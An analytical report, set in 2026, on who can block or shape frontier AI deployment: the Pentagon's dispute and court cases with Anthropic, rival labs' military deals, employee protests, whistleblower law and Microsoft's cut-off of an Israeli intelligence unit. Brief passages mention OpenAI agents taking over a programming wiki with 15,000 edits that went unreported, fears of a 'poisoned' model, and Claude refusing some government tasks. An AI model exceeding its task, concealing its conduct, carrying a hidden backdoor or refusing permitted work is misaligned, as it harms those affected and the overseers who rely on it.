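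OpenAI did not know in June that Fable 5 would return so soon. If it feared a 60-day order, a 23 per cent chance of one would have been enough to make agreeing the better choice. Losing a model that customers already use also costs more per day than postponing a launch. Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, and OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. The lawsuit over Fable 5 was too slow to help, and one by OpenAI probably would have been too.

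Officials also had reason to avoid a confrontation. An order against OpenAI would have faced the same legal doubts as the one against Anthropic, and OpenAI might have challenged it in court. If a court had ruled that using a model over the internet is not an export, Commerce would have lost the power that made companies take the requests seriously.

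## The Pentagon as customer: its dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an Anthropic customer and wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks out a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike without a person's involvement. The Pentagon would not accept either limit.

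### The contract and its two limits

Much of the public evidence about the talks comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, especially Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

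National security users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, and a looser usage policy than the public. By January 2026 they could use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The two disputed uses were always prohibited, and Anthropic had a formal veto over both. But once a model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

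In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to.

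On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use, which implied that the military could not do without a product he was also threatening to treat as a danger.

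Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

### The order to stop using Claude

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, also on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Anthropic would have to keep serving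 the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies complied quickly, although Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers outside the Pentagon talks. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and within a week the Treasury had removed it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

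Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum. The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but it makes sense if the Pentagon was using the designation to get better terms.

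### What the designation does, and to whom

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the differences between them mattered in court. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces dates from 2010. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to other agencies too, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to disrupt its use. Under both laws the agency head must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

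*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

A designation applies to the Pentagon and to its contractors' work for it, but not to the contractors' other business. A manufacturer that builds radar for the air force, for example, may not build Claude into the radar's software or hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the project. It can still use Claude to draft job advertisements or to run a service it sells to banks. Hegseth's post would have forbidden those uses too. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott, but they would not agree to an injunction against it.

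Anthropic told the California court that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. These were the company's own projections, though the government offered nothing to rebut them. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute.

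The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million. Trump and Hegseth put at least ten times that amount at risk by threatening the company's other business. Ordinary customers cannot do this, because they have no power over what other customers buy.

The threat can also affect contractors even after courts limit it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For some contractors, that may be cheaper than tracking which of their projects involve the Pentagon.

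### OpenAI takes the work

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal's terms on weapons and surveillance are central to judging what Anthropic's refusal achieved, but the court record contains little evidence of them, and that evidence comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on and dismissed it as "safety theater".

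Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. If officials followed it, OpenAI gave the military the legal permission that Anthropic had withheld, and any further restraint had to come from technical safeguards or from other terms consistent with the clause. Technical safeguards could in principle restrain a user more than Anthropic's contractual prohibitions did, because they can block a request. Amodei clearly did not expect them to, though he had just lost the contract to OpenAI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

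Anthropic's veto over Claude therefore held, since the company never agreed to the two uses and the Pentagon did not get the contract it wanted. But the refusal did not keep frontier models out of the military, because another supplier was ready to provide them. It could have prevented an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme only if Claude had been much better at the task than the alternatives, or if the other developers had also refused.

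The Pentagon's refusal to use Anthropic's products was incomplete. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it in April. The government's lawyers offered no evidence to explain why agencies would work with a company they considered an intolerable risk. The most likely explanation is that Mythos could do things other models could not, which also made it harder for the Pentagon to give up Anthropic's products.

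### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other government agencies.

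On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. She reasoned that the law concerns covert sabotage and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The four-page assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

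The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government warned instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

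Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and did not affect the designation under the 2018 act. Michael said publicly in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He relied on the facts that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the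 model would perform when needed.

Lin had considered much of the same evidence and found it unpersuasive. The government repeatedly mentioned one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The argument over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

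Katsas made a better point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that depends on Claude depends on models Anthropic has not trained yet, so Anthropic's lack of access to the current model is only partly reassuring. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should catch most built-in refusals, but no test covers everything. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that worry also applies to OpenAI's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

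The two courts also disagreed about motive. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), concluded that officials acted because of the contract dispute. It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract, and that officials acted only after it rejected the clause. Lin inferred retaliation because the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

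The timing doesn't show which motive drove the Pentagon, because Amodei made his final refusal in his public statement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Both motives seem to have played a part. The boycott of Anthropic's private business is especially hard to explain as protection for military systems, but that boycott was at issue before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit.

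Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic.

Her objection has support outside the court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's record described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

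On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

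### Who should decide on military uses?

The Pentagon's principle is a serious one, because voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. Contract terms also need interpreting, sometimes in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to work that way. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the Pentagon in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

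Anthropic's case begins with its knowledge of how its models fail. A supplier that thinks its product is unfit for a dangerous job has good reason to withhold it. This supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Amodei did raise a technical objection to surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But he also argued that surveillance law was out of date, which Anthropic has no special standing to judge. It can still turn down a sale, just as a printing firm can decline a job without being an expert on its contents.

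The two principles are compatible as long as each side can leave the deal, because the government then decides what the military does and the company decides what it sells. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary on the ultimatum, argued that the Pentagon could legitimately end the contract and had no need to go further.

Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply, as government lawyers argued in court. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors. If she was wrong about those rules, an exclusion limited to Pentagon work would be defensible, but that still wouldn't justify ordering housing regulators to stop using Claude or contractors to stop trading with Anthropic.

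The case would be harder if no other supplier were good enough. A private company's refusal would then limit what an elected government could do, and compelling the company would make its staff take part in something they considered unsafe. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, but he never had to test it because he had other vendors.

### What ordinary customers can block

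A customer that rejects a model normally stops only its own use. When federal agencies removed Claude in March 2026, everyone else could still buy it. In early 2025 Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices to protect official information, but Australians could still use it on their own phones. Both refusals took effect quickly because the customer needed nobody's consent to change its own systems, and they went no further because it controlled only those systems.

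Customers have more influence when they bargain over a model they want to keep. In 2025 the CDC complained that Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. Anthropic gave national security agencies a separate version of Claude and a more permissive policy. Even in the talks that failed, it gave up most of its remaining restrictions.

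All these changes loosened the limits on the model. Buyers mostly press for the uses they want, and the people those uses might harm, such as those under surveillance, are rarely customers. There are exceptions, such as when Google adjusted Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards in response to early testers. A hospital or bank also has reason to demand a safer product, since it may be liable when the product fails.

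Customers can still change a release much more easily than they can stop one. They caused none of the known delays to Mythos, Argon, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.1 Astra. Most customers cannot try a frontier model until it is on sale, and by then refusing it does not keep it from anyone else. The few that get early access may hesitate to object, because complaining too loudly might lose them access to the next model.

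## Employee protests from Project Maven to the Pentagon contracts of 2026

A developer can't build, test or run a frontier model without its employees, who know about the model long before most customers do. Most employees have no formal say over its release, but they can refuse to work on it, resign, or tell outsiders what they know. Their clearest success came at Google in 2018, over a military contract.

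### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help operators identify what was in drone footage. Google had an 18-month contract for the project. In a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

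Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to end its Project Maven contract, and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers signed another letter with the same request. Google had reason to care about their opinion because it recruited from their field.

On 1 June 2018 Google's executives told staff that they would not renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is fairly good evidence that the protest caused the decision. Days later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

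The employees got less than they had asked for. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and that it had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. The protest ended Google's part in the programme, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main one, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's software.

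Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google had written the pledge itself and, unlike OpenAI with its later commitments to California, owed it to nobody in particular, so the company could drop it without asking anyone.

### The dismissals over Project Nimbus

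Google was much less tolerant of employee protest in 2024. Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Some Google employees had objected to the contract since 2021, and the war in Gaza strengthened their opposition. On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Greene's successor, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine of them.

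Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the protesters' count, and kept the contract. It said the dismissed employees had disrupted the workplace and prevented colleagues from working. The protest group, No Tech for Apartheid, replied that some of them had only been bystanders.

The tactics differed from those of 2018, and an employer can dismiss people more easily for occupying an office than for signing a letter. Google also had more to lose, because Nimbus was far bigger than the contract it had held for Maven. According to internal emails leaked in 2018, Google's share of Maven was $15 million over 18 months, though its sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Withdrawing from Nimbus would also have meant breaking a contract with a government that was already using the service, whereas the staff of 2018 had only needed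 Google to let a contract expire.

### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories were trying to stop the Pentagon from getting around Anthropic's limits by turning to its rivals. If both companies had also refused, the Pentagon would have had few good alternatives.

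An open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The count soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*), and later reached nearly a thousand (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

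More than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on the company's Gemini models, according to The Decoder. Labour unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft asked those companies to refuse too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that their request also covered contracts signed by "the frontier labs they invest in".

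OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, and Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use". At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI later said the part of the contract OpenAI published seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He cautioned that unpublished parts might undermine the guarantee.

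If the guarantee holds, the protests probably helped win a condition. The customers' boycott may have mattered as much as the staff's objections, but neither stopped the deal.

When news leaked in April that Google was about to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the plan. In early May, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, put the total at around a thousand. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

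Under the contract, Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no obligation Google could enforce. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. Those uses are broad enough to include buying personal data from commercial brokers and having an AI system assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

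Dean was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). His seniority did not stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms the following month.

### Why staff had more power in 2018

The 2018 protest involved a much larger share of the workforce. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees then, and nearly 5 per cent of them opposed Maven. By 2026 it had more than twice as many employees, and well under 1 per cent signed the letter about Gemini. According to the DeepMind researcher, many did not know there was anything to sign because Google never clearly told them about the contract.

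Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, said the company had learned from the episode. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. She added that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position, and that tech workers had never organised well because their employers had usually treated them well.

A petition by itself does a company little harm. It has force because the signatories might stop working, and how much force depends on how many people the job needs. Suppose that twelve engineers know how to run a model on a classified network and that the work takes ten of them. Any three can stop it by refusing. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of a stoppage is about 11 per cent. If AI tools improve until six engineers can do the job, seven would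 have to refuse, and the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000.

In practice, engineers influence each other, so they tend to refuse together. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board's dismissal of Altman was reversed. But automation still reduces engineers' power, and the DeepMind researcher thought that shrinking headcounts had already made it harder to organize resistance like that which ended Google's work on Maven.

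Competition for scarce researchers makes it easier for employees to leave, because they can expect another offer, but it also means that they may soon be using the same skills on a similar model elsewhere. A Google engineer who objected to the Pentagon's terms in May 2026 would have found that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar ones.

Pay in shares makes leaving more expensive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mitchell that he left two months before any of his shares vested, or became his outright. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Employees whose shares have vested can afford to leave, but they profit from successful launches while they stay, so they are less independent than they look. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, though he criticised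 both companies.

Someone who resigns also gives up any influence over the next release. If the most worried researchers leave first, those left to judge a model will be less worried on average. Those who stay often reason, as the companies do, that someone less careful would otherwise take their place. This can be true of each person, but if they all act on it, nobody refuses.

### Warning officials

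Employees who cannot stop a decision may know things that would help someone who can. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. They argued that the plan would also strip the two officials of their power to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiaries, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Earlier that month, twelve former employees had made a similar case to the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

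OpenAI dropped that part of the plan twelve days after the letter, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general. The petition was not the only pressure on the company, since the officials were already examining the plan and a coalition of California charities and labour groups had also asked the state to halt it. But the former employees knew how OpenAI had once described the purpose of its structure, and some had joined because of it. The later agreement with California strengthened the safety committee's right to halt releases, so the petition may have done more to create a lasting veto than any of the letters to managers.

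The nine signatories had already left OpenAI, and speaking out is riskier for current employees. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* faulted them for giving few details, though people bound by such agreements could not easily have given many. Until shortly before June 2024, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

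California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

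The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who finds that managers have misreported a result would qualify, but a researcher who trains models might not. The act does not protect employees who post warnings on social media. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little for a Google engineer who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of Gemini. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it doesn't help when the dangerous activity is legal.

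A protected report can't stop a release by itself, and the act provides for fines but no power to halt one. The report is mainly useful for informing people who can halt a release or go to court. An employee's report could reach OpenAI's safety committee or California's attorney general before a launch, but employees don't always make one. According to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), researchers found in 2026 that OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

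Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording every challenge to a decision before the company acts on it. An outside supervisor would see who had objected, and the public would see only that someone had, so that "a junior person can say no without paying a penalty". This would protect objectors better than a right to sue after being fired, provided the supervisor could act on the record.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 change a release?

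Coxon had worked for three years on the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In the second week of September he announced on social media that he was leaving the industry, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within days. Researchers had also left both companies with public warnings in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*), but those warnings had much less effect.

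Two senior colleagues at Anthropic backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This is his personal estimate, and other researchers put the chance near zero. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

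These warnings followed a July petition in which staff at several frontier companies asked the US government to help "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatories, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, counted more than 1,300. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, instead links the pauses to the summer's hacking incidents and describes them as pauses in evaluations. The incidents seem the more likely cause, since both companies announced the pauses along with the incidents.

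On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access similar to its employees' and the right to publish their findings, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw another motive in avoiding a crackdown whose terms others would set.

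Amodei cited the run of safety incidents and faster progress, as models increasingly help to build their successors. He did not give the resignation as a reason, but Coxon may still have affected the timing, because his post put pressure on every laboratory. Evaluators who can publish their findings still cannot block a release.

There is no public evidence that Coxon's warning stopped or delayed a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about two weeks after he left. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, and none of the public statements included a promise to stop. Coxon had not asked anyone to hold back a particular model. He told Mitchell that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so.

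OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised security concerns. They had test results for the unreleased model and took them to managers who could still postpone the launch. The public alarm may have made those managers more willing to listen, though OpenAI's explanation concerned the model's behaviour and did not mention the resignation.

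## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit and the power of cloud hosts

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit, after a press investigation and months of protest by its own employees. Refusing to run a leading developer's model would be a bigger step than cutting off services to one customer, and no large cloud company is publicly known to have taken it.

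### What a host controls

A cloud host controls the machines that run a model, so it can turn the model off. It usually also runs a marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where business customers choose among many developers' models and pay through their cloud account. A developer whose model is removed from the marketplace can still sell it directly, but losing the machines is more serious because the developer's own service may depend on them.

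A cloud host also has power over its customers, because it can suspend their accounts for violating its terms of use. Microsoft's terms require human oversight and access controls for AI and prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

A host can therefore use its veto in two ways. It can refuse to serve a developer's model, which stops anyone from using the model through that host, or it can refuse a particular use, which cuts off only one customer. Refusing a use is much less disruptive, but the host first has to find out what the customer is doing.

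### The phone calls stored in the Netherlands

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both organisations then built the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The article was published in August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

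Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The company said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it needed space for audio files.

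In May 2025, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms, but warned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025). After the August investigation, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the lawyers reviewed the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages rather than the ministry's files. They found evidence of the Dutch storage and of the use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a memo to employees, Brad Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". Microsoft's engineers had been working with the unit since early 2022, so the company needed more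 than three years and the Guardian's help to establish what its customer was doing.

### What Microsoft switched off

Smith, Microsoft's president, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled "specified" Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025) called the move the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

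The ministry kept most of the services it bought from Microsoft, including software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The same AI services remained available to everyone else, so no AI developer lost its customer base. The veto covered one unit's use of Azure and did not affect whether a frontier model reached the public.

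The cut-off also seems to have come too late to stop the unit from moving the calls elsewhere. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian report, says that Unit 8200 apparently moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the Guardian's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed.

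The unit's archive evidently did not tie it to Microsoft, although a large archive can tie a customer to its host. Moving 8,000 terabytes in five days would need a connection of about 150 gigabits per second, which is practical between large data centres. The unit could also have bought its own servers, which one source familiar with the project said would have been significantly cheaper than using Azure. However, Sariel had turned to Microsoft because military servers alone could not hold everything he wanted to keep.

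The unit may have been worried about European law as well as Microsoft. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry had warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services, and that the Netherlands was preparing such a law. Moving the data out of the Netherlands would have protected it from a Dutch court as well as from Microsoft.

### Who brought about the decision?

The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, which includes Microsoft employees, wanted the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May 2025. In August, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Protesters also held a sit-in at Smith's office. The New Arab reported that a dozen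 employees faced dismissal or arrest. Sixty investors with $80 million of shares had also asked for better checks on how customers used Microsoft's AI.

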